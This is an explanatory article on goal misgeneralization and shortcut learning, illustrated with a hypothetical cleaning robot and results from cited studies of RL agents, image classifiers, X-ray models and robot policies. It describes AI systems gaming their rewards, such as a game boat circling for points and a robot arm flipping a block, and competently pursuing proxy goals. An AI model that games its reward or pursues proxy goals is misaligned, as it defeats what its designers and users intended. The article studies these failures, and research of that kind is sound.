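# Incidental features of the training setup becoming part of a learned goal

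## How a detail of training can become part of a goal

Machine learning systems learn from a limited set of training situations, and some properties of those situations accompany success without being part of what the designers wanted. These properties are *incidental features*. For example, the target of a task may be in the same corner every time, or a helper may always be in the room. A system can do well in training by tracking an incidental feature, and nobody may notice until the system encounters a situation where the feature no longer accompanies success.

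When a system then skilfully pursues the wrong thing, researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published the first experiments designed to show it. They had earlier called it "objective robustness failure" and took the current name from Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, point to an earlier form of the idea, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 distinction between benign failures, where a system stops behaving capably in a new situation, and malign ones, where it capably pursues something unintended.

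Designers train such systems in two main ways. In training by examples, or *supervised learning*, they give the system inputs paired with the right outputs, such as photographs labeled with the names of the animals in them, and adjust it until it reproduces those outputs. In training by reward, or *reinforcement learning*, the system acts by trial and error and receives a number, the *reward*, that depends on the outcome. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for putting a mug in the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

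Training produces a *policy*, the rule (usually a neural network) that the system uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Training shapes the policy only through the situations that occur during training. A *distribution shift* is any difference between those situations and the ones the system meets later.

### The lamp and the dirt

Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot by reward. It builds several thousand practice rooms with different furniture and floors, and puts ten patches of dirt in each. The robot gains one point for every patch it removes and nothing for anything else. The company wants clean floors, and the points measure exactly that, so the reward is correct. But the builders always put the dirt under a standing lamp, because the cameras recording the sessions need light. After training, the robot can cross any practice room, steer round the chairs and remove all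 ten patches.

The company now sends the robot into a home where the lamp stands in one corner and the dirt lies by the door.

The robot may drive to the door and clean. If so, it scores ten and has generalized correctly, because the lamp played no part in what it learned, or at least no part that matters here.

The robot may instead steer round the sofa, stop under the lamp and brush a clean floor. It still drives and brushes as well as before, but it scores zero, or perhaps one if it crosses a patch of dirt on the way. This is goal misgeneralization. The *intended goal* was to clean the dirt, but the robot behaves as if it had a *proxy goal* of going to the lamp and brushing there. Both goals led to the same behaviour in every practice room. The home is a *distinguishing case*, a situation where pursuing the proxy goal gives a worse result than pursuing the intended one.

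The robot may instead turn in circles, push against the sofa and wander off, perhaps because it has never encountered a carpet. This is a capability failure. It also scores badly, though it may well score better than the robot under the lamp, since aimless driving crosses some dirt by chance. Somebody therefore has to look at what the robot does, because the score alone cannot separate goal misgeneralization from incompetence.

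*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that showed both kinds of failure. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often alongside an expert partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which was a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralization: it skilfully avoided obstacles as it followed the new partner, and kept losing reward. It would usually have earned a reward of zero or one by doing nothing or acting at random. Langosco and colleagues consider this second kind of failure more worrying because a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent agent causes accidents.

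### When the reward itself is wrong

In all three versions of the lamp story the company wrote its reward correctly, but systems can also go wrong because the designers wrote the reward incorrectly. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, which is also commonly called *reward hacking*. In one of their examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the block.

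Dharna and colleagues retell the best-known case, a boat in the video game CoastRunners. The designers wanted it to win races and used the game's score as the reward. The boat found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never needed to finish the course, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Dharna and colleagues also suggest that a cleaning robot may hide things under tables and in the wrong cupboards if its reward counts only visible clutter.

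Langosco and colleagues distinguish a misspecified reward from a misgeneralized goal by how well the system scores on the reward used to train it. A system with a misspecified reward scores highly while doing something unwanted, whereas a system with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly. More practice in rooms where the lamp and the dirt are apart should correct the robot under the lamp, because the reward in those rooms favours cleaning. But more practice under the clutter reward would only make a robot better at hiding things, so the designers have to rewrite that reward.

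This distinction can be hard to apply. Suppose the company had awarded points for minutes spent brushing under the lamp, because the dirt was always there. A robot trained this way could behave exactly like the misgeneralizing one, in the practice rooms and in the home. But the fault would lie in the reward, since the robot would still earn full points for brushing under the lamp in the home. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know what the reward would have been in the new situation, which we cannot learn by watching the robot.

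Shah and colleagues ran into this difficulty with InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. The model still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps the tuning included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted nearly all of it. That would be goal misgeneralization. But the people who rated answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, and they may have preferred this sort of answer, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues don't decide between the two explanations.

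Usage of the term "specification gaming" also varies. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the "task specification", and on that broad reading a set of practice rooms with a lamp over every patch of dirt is itself a badly written specification. Shah and colleagues use the term only where the feedback was incorrect. They describe the feedback in goal misgeneralization as *underspecified*. Every point the robot received was right, but the points fitted more than one goal. The narrower usage is more useful here because it separates two faults that need different repairs.

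### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues give one of the two standard verbal definitions of goal misgeneralization. It occurs when an agent in a changed environment gets low reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. The definition requires the agent's behaviour to be goal-directed, which they test by asking whether a goal explains its movements better than an unoptimized mechanism does. Their main example is an agent in the video game CoinRun that runs to the end of the level and usually ignores the coin it was supposed to collect.

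Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. On their account goal misgeneralization occurs when three things hold in the new setting:

- the system is capable of achieving the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with that goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

A system's behaviour is *consistent with* a goal if the system already performs the corresponding task well, without further tuning. A system is *capable* of a task if it could learn to perform the task well with little tuning compared with the training needed to learn it from scratch. This account of capability is provisional. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal or to desire it. This differs from earlier work on *mesa-optimization*, which dealt with trained models that run an internal search for ways to meet an explicitly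 represented objective.

The capability condition matters in practice if, for example, the robot's dirt sensor works only in bright light. In the home, the robot drives to the lamp, and modest retraining would not help it find dirt in the dark by the door. This is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the robot heads purposefully for the lamp and scores badly. It is a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition, because the robot could not have done what its designers wanted. Shah and colleagues' definition seems closer to the worry behind the term, which is about skills put to the wrong use. It is also harder to apply, because a tester has to retrain the system, or at least prompt it differently, to find out what it could have done.

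Neither definition specifies how bad the result must be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define low reward and that Shah and colleagues set no reference value, although they show a random policy for comparison in two of their experiments. A robot that spends most of its time under the lamp but cleans four out of ten patches is a borderline case under either definition.

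Later formal versions narrow this gap but don't close it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) require much more skill. The agent must act optimally for the intended goal in training and optimally for some other goal in the new situations. They say only that its behaviour there must be "very suboptimal" for the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a threshold. They count a situation as distinguishing when some policy that is ideal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible result on the intended goal by more than a certain amount, which somebody still has to choose.

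### Goal, habit or wrong cue

Suppose a tester has watched the robot drive to the lamp in fifty homes. At least three explanations fit what she saw. The lamp may be the robot's goal, in which case it would head there from anywhere, by whatever route is open. The robot may have a habit of repeating movements that ended under the lamp in the practice rooms and happen to end there in these homes too. Or it may be heading for dirt and mistaking bright floor for dirty floor. Every experiment on incidental features raises the question of whether dependence on the feature is a goal, a habit or a misread cue.

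Simple tests can resolve some of this ambiguity. If the tester blocks the usual route and the robot finds another, the habit explanation becomes much weaker. If the robot ignores a lamp that is switched off and drives to a patch of sunlight, it had learned to track light rather than the lamp. Similarly, in CoinRun, "move right" and "go to the wall at the end" both described the agent's behaviour until Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments.

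It is harder to tell whether a system has learned a wrong goal or is using a wrong cue for the right one. A robot that seeks dirt but mistakes light for it may behave the same in every room as a robot that seeks light. If an engineer could replace only the vision system, the two could be told apart, because only the dirt-seeking robot would then start to clean. Shah and colleagues would count both robots as having the misgeneralized goal, because both perform the task of reaching the light. This is a reasonable convention for describing behaviour, but it does not establish what would repair the robot or how it would act if it were more capable.

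Psychologists have long drawn a similar distinction in animals, between goal-directed actions and habits. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, a review of laboratory work on learning, animals apparently perform goal-directed actions with a representation of the goal in memory, and perform habits more automatically, without one. Researchers commonly test for the difference by making the outcome less valuable and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Goal-directed behaviour typically does, while a habit can persist. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if the experimenter fails to devalue the outcome properly, a goal-directed action looks like a habit.

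The comparison is relevant to the agent that followed its partner round the spheres. Its observations included its past reward, so it had the information that it was losing, but it followed the partner anyway. Shah and colleagues describe the agent as competently pursuing the goal of following the partner. A psychologist might see a habit that persists after it is no longer rewarded. Both descriptions fit, and the choice between them depends on whether one thinks the agent valued the reward or being near the partner.

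*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a related failure as a habit. An agent saw a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and had to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It gained one point for the right goal, lost one for the wrong goal and lost a tenth of a point per step. The trained agent took one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, so it could forget the signal and go by its location. The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one path to the other, and it could no longer choose the correct goal. The agent's own regular movements had created the link between location and colour, which was not built into the maze. Saying that the agent stopped using the signal explains the result as well as saying that it pursued whichever goal lay at the end of its current path, and assumes less.

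Three lines of research study different parts of these failures. Research on *causal confusion* studies systems that learn from an expert's actions or a person's preferences and mistake something that merely accompanies those actions or preferences for their cause. Research on *shortcut learning* studies decision rules, mostly in classifiers, that work on the training data and standard tests but fail when an incidental feature changes. Research on *goal misgeneralization* studies systems that keep their skills in new situations but use them to pursue a proxy goal.

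Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish shortcut learning from goal misgeneralization by what the shortcut replaces. In shortcut learning it replaces a policy, and in goal misgeneralization it replaces a whole reward function. Shah and colleagues don't make this distinction. They count a classifier that answers "wolf" whenever a picture contains snow as having the misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. This stretches the word "goal", because a classifier gives one answer and stops. A tester can't block its route and see whether it persists, so it is much harder to tell a goal from a wrong cue. Langosco and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly for this reason, since it lets researchers distinguish an agent's understanding of its environment from what the agent uses that understanding to achieve.

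## Theory: why training data can leave the goal undecided

A neural network's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, numbers that the training algorithm adjusts to raise the network's score on the training data. Shah and colleagues begin their account of misgeneralization by noting that two settings of the parameters can both score well on the training data but behave differently on other data.

The cleaning robot's practice rooms always had a lamp over the dirt. One setting of its parameters makes it steer towards dirt, another makes it steer towards lamps, and both score ten in every practice room. The algorithm uses only the scores, so the data cannot distinguish the two settings, and adding another thousand rooms of the same kind would not change that.

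Training still has to end with one setting, and according to Shah and colleagues, which one depends on inductive bias and chance. *Inductive bias* is the tendency of a kind of network and training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. For example, a network may learn to detect a large bright shape sooner than a faint texture. Once the robot scores ten by tracking the lamp, it makes no errors that could push its parameters towards tracking dirt. Chance matters because training usually starts from random parameter values, so two runs on the same rooms can end in different policies.

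### Why a proxy may be easier to learn

Many tasks leave room for two solutions, but only some of them produce a system that skilfully pursues the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions that have to hold before this can happen:

- the training environment is diverse enough for the system to learn robust skills;
- some proxy correlates with the intended goal in training, and correlates with it much less, or negatively, in the new environment.

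If the company had used a single practice room, the robot could have memorized a list of turns. In a home, it would have followed that list and hit the sofa, which is a capability failure. The variety of furniture and floors taught the robot to find its way around, which also made it able to reach the wrong place. Because the robot succeeded in training, pursuing its goal must have earned points in the practice rooms, so a wrong goal has to be a proxy for the intended one.

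The argument for diversity is looser than the argument for a proxy. It rests on the observation that reinforcement learning algorithms tend to memorize action sequences in narrow environments. But a system can get its skills in other ways. If an engineer wrote the robot's steering software by hand, one practice room might be enough to teach the robot to go to lamps.

The two conditions don't guarantee goal misgeneralization. Both would also hold for a robot that learned to seek dirt, since it would have trained in the same varied rooms with the same lamp available as a proxy. Langosco and colleagues describe the conditions as quite weak, since almost every real task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. They conclude that the outcome depends mostly on whether inductive bias favours the proxy.

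Langosco and colleagues give two reasons to expect that an agent will often learn a proxy. First, a proxy may use simpler features. A large, bright lamp is easier to recognize than dirt, which looks different on every floor. Second, a proxy may be *denser*, providing feedback more often. The robot earns a point only when it removes a patch of dirt, but its distance from the lamp changes with every movement. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction, although humans tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. They also cite a 2010 finding by Singh and colleagues that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained on a proxy. A proxy can therefore be the better goal for a limited agent, at least while the training conditions last.

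These reasons support an expectation, but no one can use them to calculate which goal a particular network will learn. With different training data, they could support the opposite expectation. If the company had used lamps of many shapes and sizes, and the dirt had always been black on a white floor, dirt would have been the simpler feature.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

An observer who wants to work out the robot's goal faces a similar problem. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state an agent can be in, and *inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of how to infer that function from the agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell, who introduced the problem, noted that infinitely many reward functions may fit the same behaviour in a fixed environment.

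In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. One of them, *representational* ambiguity, remains however many environments the observer tries. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, changes none of the agent's choices. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A reward function that gives every state the same number also fits any behaviour, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

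*Experimental* ambiguity arises when two reward functions produce the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but different behaviour elsewhere. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent on a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a square marked x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. The observer can distinguish these explanations by moving the walls. In one new layout, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

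Each environment rules out the reward functions under which the observed behaviour would not have been optimal, leaving only those that fit the behaviour in every environment. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can design any environment on a fixed set of states can identify the reward function as precisely as desired, apart from the representational ambiguity. The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. A single environment can be far less informative. In simulated 10-by-10 mazes where the best square was worth 10 points, the best estimate from one maze was wrong by more than 5 points on at least one square.

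Langosco and colleagues see goal misgeneralization as a similar problem, in which the ambiguity affects what the agent learns. Because of the lamp, the practice rooms don't determine which goal the robot acquires, and watching the robot in those rooms doesn't reveal which one it acquired. A room with the lamp and the dirt in different places would help with both problems. However, Amin and Singh's guarantee assumes that the agent acts optimally for one fixed reward function in every environment. A trained network may not, which would make its behaviour in one room a less reliable guide to its behaviour in another.

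### When distinguishing cases are rare

A real set of practice rooms would probably include a few with the lamp in the wrong place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out how many such exceptions training can contain while still allowing a policy that pursues the proxy.

A *level* here is a single situation, such as one practice room. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is ideal for the proxy goal is also ideal for the intended goal there. It is *distinguishing* if at least one policy that is ideal for the proxy goal loses more than a threshold, C, on the intended goal. Both definitions cover only policies that pursue the proxy, because they are used to determine whether training in a level discourages those policies. A distinguishing level discourages some of them but not necessarily all. For example, if two equally short routes lead to the lamp and the dirt lies on one of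 them, a lamp-seeking robot that takes that route may clean the floor anyway.

The theorem uses three more quantities. Alpha (α) is the share of distinguishing levels in training, and beta (β) is their share once the system is in use. Epsilon (ε) is the slack in the training process. Standard reinforcement learning tries to maximize the *expected value*, the average score over the training levels, but real training doesn't fully reach the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume that training may produce any policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible. They scale all scores to run from 0 to 1.

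They prove that if α ≤ ε, training may produce a policy that is ideal for the proxy goal in use and falls short of the best possible result on the intended goal by more than β × C. The proof constructs such a policy:

1. The policy pursues the proxy in every level. In each distinguishing level, it does so in a way that loses more than C on the intended goal.
2. In non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, because there the proxy leads to ideal behaviour.
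3. In distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, the whole range of scores. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the slack.
4. In use, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than β × C.

Suppose the company builds 10,000 practice rooms and the lamp and the dirt are apart in 100 of them, so α is 0.01. Let the slack ε be 0.02. A robot that removes all ten patches in a room scores 1. A lamp-seeking robot also scores 1 in the 9,900 ordinary rooms. In the other 100, it crosses two patches on its way to the lamp and scores 0.2, a loss of 0.8. Its average loss in training is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, which is within the slack of 0.02. If the lamp and the dirt are apart in every customer's home, β is 1 and its average loss there is 0.8.

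It helps to compare this robot with one that seeks dirt but always misses 2 percent of it:

| Robot | Average score in training | Average score in homes |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks dirt and misses none | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Seeks lamps | 0.992 | 0.20 |
| Seeks dirt and misses 2 percent | 0.980 | 0.98 |

A company that chose between the last two robots by training score would pick the lamp-seeking one.

The condition α ≤ ε allows for the largest possible loss, 1, in each distinguishing level. Here the loss is only 0.8, so the lamp-seeking robot stays within the slack as long as distinguishing rooms make up no more than 2.5 percent of training. A robot that goes to the wrong place in only half of those rooms would stay within the slack up to 5 percent. Perfect training still permits the lamp-seeking robot if there are no distinguishing rooms, but rules it out if there are any, because the robot loses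 points there that another policy would have earned.

The theorem proves that this failure is possible, but not that it is likely. The policies within the slack include the ideal dirt-seeking one, and the theorem assigns no probability to any of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they did not model inductive bias. The policy in their proof may also be contrived. They choose its behaviour separately for each level and make it do badly wherever the proxy allows, and a real network might never learn anything like it. They also prove that a different training objective, minimizing worst-case regret, rules out such failures among the levels available for training.

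### What an agent knows and what it pursues

Friedl and colleagues define a stricter kind of ambiguity. A training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* if two goals have exactly the same set of optimal policies under every distribution of situations used in training. For example, suppose a company trains a system to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The goals "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" then require the same answers in training, but different answers on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

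Suppose a training method could produce any agent that is capable in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the environment is ambiguous in this way, and the two goals diverge substantially elsewhere, the method could produce an agent that misgeneralizes. This follows almost directly from the definitions and depends mainly on the assumption that the method doesn't favor some capable agents over others. The result shows that correct feedback alone cannot guarantee the right goal. It doesn't show that real methods will fail, because their inductive biases make some capable agents more likely than others.

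A more capable system might avoid the problem because it would understand that lamps don't cause dirt. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a *causal model* of its environment, which seems to support this idea. A causal model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each effect given its causes. Richens and Everitt treat a distribution shift as an *intervention*, an outside change to some of the variables.

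The proof works by recovering the model from the agent's choices. An algorithm mixes interventions in varying proportions and finds the proportions at which the agent's best decision changes. From these turning points, it works out the causal diagram and its probabilities for all the variables that influence the agent's *utility*, the measure of how well it does. If the agent is only close to optimal, the recovered model is approximate, and for small shortfalls its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. The proof covers almost all tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as classification. It therefore doesn't strictly apply to a robot that removes dirt, but the same idea applies. A robot that cleaned well however the company rearranged the lamps and the dirt would need to have learned that moving a lamp does not move the dirt.

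This result constrains what a capable agent knows, but not its goal. As Friedl and colleagues point out, Richens and Everitt take the utility function as given. They start with an agent that already does well by that utility after every shift and work out what it must have learned. They do not show that an agent with the same knowledge would pursue the same utility. Suppose we replace the goal "clean the dirt" with "reach the lamp". A robot that reached the lamp after every rearrangement would also need a good causal model of what determines where lamps stand. It might also know where the dirt is and still drive past it, and better knowledge would mainly make it better at finding lamps.

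An agent that has acted in only one environment may have the wrong causal model. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an observer knows what an agent is trying to maximize, and that the agent has learned the exact effect of each of its actions in training. They then ask what the agent will do when the environment changes. In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, and a patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two causal models match every probability in the training data. If every patient also takes a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value, then under one model A works for 20 percent of patients and B for 80 percent. Under the other, A works for 80 percent and B for 40 percent. The observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

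Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one of the agent's possible decisions. Roughly speaking, ruling one out is easier if the new circumstances were already common in training. In the medical example, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

If the medical AI chose the worse treatment, it could still be trying to help the patient but have the wrong causal model, like the robot that seeks dirt but mistakes light for it.

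### Correlations that an agent's own behaviour creates

The builders of the practice rooms created the misleading correlation in the lamp story, but in the maze with the green and purple signals, the agent created it by keeping to one path for each colour. Suau and colleagues call this *policy confounding* and the maze the Frozen T-Maze. Early in training, the agent moves roughly at random and may reach any square after either signal, so it has to remember the signal to choose the right goal. Once it settles on its two paths, the network can ignore the signal after the first step without losing any reward. While the agent keeps to those paths, nothing in its training data corrects this. The failure appears only when something, such as the ice, pushes the agent off its path.

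Suau and colleagues define policy confounding by comparing what the agent observes under its own policy with what it would observe if somebody intervened. When the trained agent reaches the green goal by itself, the reward is always +1, because it goes there only after a green signal. If somebody placed the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, the reward could be +1 or −1. Policy confounding occurs when the information the agent keeps, here its location, predicts rewards or later events differently in these two cases.

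A designer could inspect this maze beforehand and find no incidental feature to remove. Policy confounding is therefore harder to anticipate than the problem caused by a lamp that stands over the dirt in every room.

The experiments fit this explanation. Agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from the current policy's behaviour, at first improved in the icy maze, but their scores then fell as they committed to particular paths. Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from a store of older experience, kept performing optimally with and without ice. But their performance on ice declined too when the store held 10,000 experiences instead of 100,000. Replacing a fifth of the PPO agents' actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze, but random noise was not enough in another environment, Key2Door.

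*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) examines how the algorithm weights each experience. It uses a version of Key2Door in which the agent must collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. The agent can see whether it has the key. Even an agent that moves at random has the key 83 percent of the time when it is next to the door. This rises to 99.9 percent for an agent that chooses the best action 90 percent of the time. The network can therefore learn to move towards the door from that square and ignore the key. An agent that has learned this goes to the door and earns nothing if it starts an episode there without the key.

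Algorithms like PPO adjust the policy more strongly after some actions than others. They can weight an action by its *Q-value*, the total reward expected to follow it, or by its *advantage*, the Q-value minus the average value of all the situations the network treats as the same. Suau proves that the advantage includes a factor that shrinks as a combination of situation and action becomes more common.

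The effect is large in the corridor when the network tracks only location and the agent is on the square next to the door. Moving to the door with the key has a Q-value of 1 under every policy, but its advantage is 0.305 for an agent that moves at random and 0.006 for one that chooses the best action 90 percent of the time. Moving to the door without the key has a Q-value of 0, and its advantage is −0.695 for the first agent and −0.994 for the second. Weighting by advantage therefore gives routine successes very little influence and rare failures a lot. Under raw Q-values, the routine successes dominate, so training does little to make the network track the key.

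Suau tested this in three small grid environments, including the Frozen T-Maze. PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and the altered versions, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered ones. The PPO agents in the earlier experiments failed even though PPO normally uses advantages. Suau's explanation is that most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch of data, which removes the useful weighting. Agents trained with this rescaling did fail in the altered Key2Door environment.

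The weighting may not be the whole explanation. In the Frozen T-Maze, the agents trained on advantages also kept using a variety of paths, whereas those trained on Q-values settled on one path for each signal. That variety would itself have weakened the correlation between location and signal. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks and does not guarantee that a network trained on advantages will learn the true causes of reward.

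## Shortcut learning in image classifiers and robots

Training data can leave a network free to rely on an incidental feature, and much of the early evidence that real networks do so came from image classifiers. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) brought this evidence together under the name "shortcut learning" and illustrated the idea with a small experiment.

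"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a simple network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, every star was in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position.

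Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules that a network could learn into four levels, each narrower than the one before:

1. All possible rules, including useless ones. "Answer 'star' if there is a white pixel" fails even in training, because moons contain white pixels too.
2. Rules that work on the training pictures. Some of these overfit, which means that they fail on new pictures of the same kind.
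3. Rules that also work on new pictures of the same kind. Shortcuts reach this level. Going by position is one, and counting white pixels is another, since the moons were smaller than the stars.
4. The intended rule, which here is to go by shape. It still works when the position or size changes.

An ordinary test can't distinguish the last two levels. Developers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. A random split puts the same correlations in both parts, so the position rule and the shape rule get the same score. To tell the rules apart, developers need to test on pictures in which position and shape point to different answers.

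The type of network also matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have used this shortcut. The data allowed the position rule, and the simpler network's inductive bias led it to learn that rule.

### Animals in new places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with photographs of cows labeled by a commercial recognition service. The service labeled a cow in a pasture correctly, with 99 percent confidence. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

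Beery and colleagues then measured the problem using camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. Each camera photographs nearly the same background every time. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 places in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten places, then tested it on pictures taken there on other days and on pictures from nine new places. The mix of species was similar in both tests. The classifier was wrong on 19 percent of pictures from the familiar places and 41 percent of pictures from the new ones.

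This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the background, though people often cite it as evidence that classifiers recognize animals by their background. The places also differed in lighting and camera type. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures closely around the animals, the error rates fell but were still more than twice as high in new places (20 percent) as in familiar ones (8 percent). The classifier depended on something about the place, and the background was probably only part of it.

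Adding more pictures of the same places only slightly improved the classifier's accuracy in new places, from 80.6 percent with a quarter of the cropped training pictures to 83.4 percent with all of them.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) came closer to isolating one feature in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34 percent of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2 percent did. They measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

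A network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. Ranking the held-out images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily learn to do this, because a separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, but most regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital.

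The pneumonia network trained on images from both hospitals was about as good at finding pneumonia as networks trained on each hospital separately. It scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, where identifying the hospital could not help it, and the separately trained networks scored 0.802 and 0.750. It gained the rest of its overall score by telling the hospitals apart. Geirhos and colleagues' description of the network as predicting reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all" is therefore too strong.

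Zech and colleagues then varied how strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
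| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network that scored best on held-out X-rays scored worst on the X-rays from Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so those scores are imprecise, but the gap between the two tests was statistically significant for all four unbalanced datasets and absent for the balanced one.

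This design gives good evidence that a network depends on an incidental feature, because the researchers changed little besides that feature. But a classifier gives one answer and stops, so the experiment doesn't show that the network learned a wrong goal.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

Robots act over many steps. Many recent ones use a *vision-language-action model*, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. These policies learn mainly by copying demonstrations, which can also lead to causal confusion.

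In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot demonstrations from many laboratories. In a simulated scene, they told each policy to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently went through the task of picking up a Coke can instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but in different sub-datasets with different surroundings.

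If the scene already predicts the instruction, a policy loses little in training by ignoring the instruction. *APT* (2026) shows that if the uncertainty remaining about the instruction after seeing the image is at most ε, a policy that uses only the image can get within ε of the best possible training loss. Ordinary tests can miss the problem when their scenes also predict the instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6 percent of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for a policy trained with them.

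Xing and colleagues wanted to know whether the structure of the robot data encourages this. They used pretrained networks to convert the first image of each demonstration, and each instruction, into a list of numbers, so that similar images or instructions end up close together. They then calculated two measures:

- *Diversity* within a sub-dataset is 1 divided by the average of e^(−td²) over pairs of its items, where d is the distance between the two items.
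- *Disparity* between sub-datasets is 1 divided by the same average over pairs of items from different sub-datasets.

The robot sub-datasets were far less diverse than common image collections, in both images and text. Even DROID, a newer dataset designed for variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse. The sub-datasets also formed separate clusters with almost no overlap, which Xing and colleagues call *fragmentation*. Only 165 of 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one sub-dataset.

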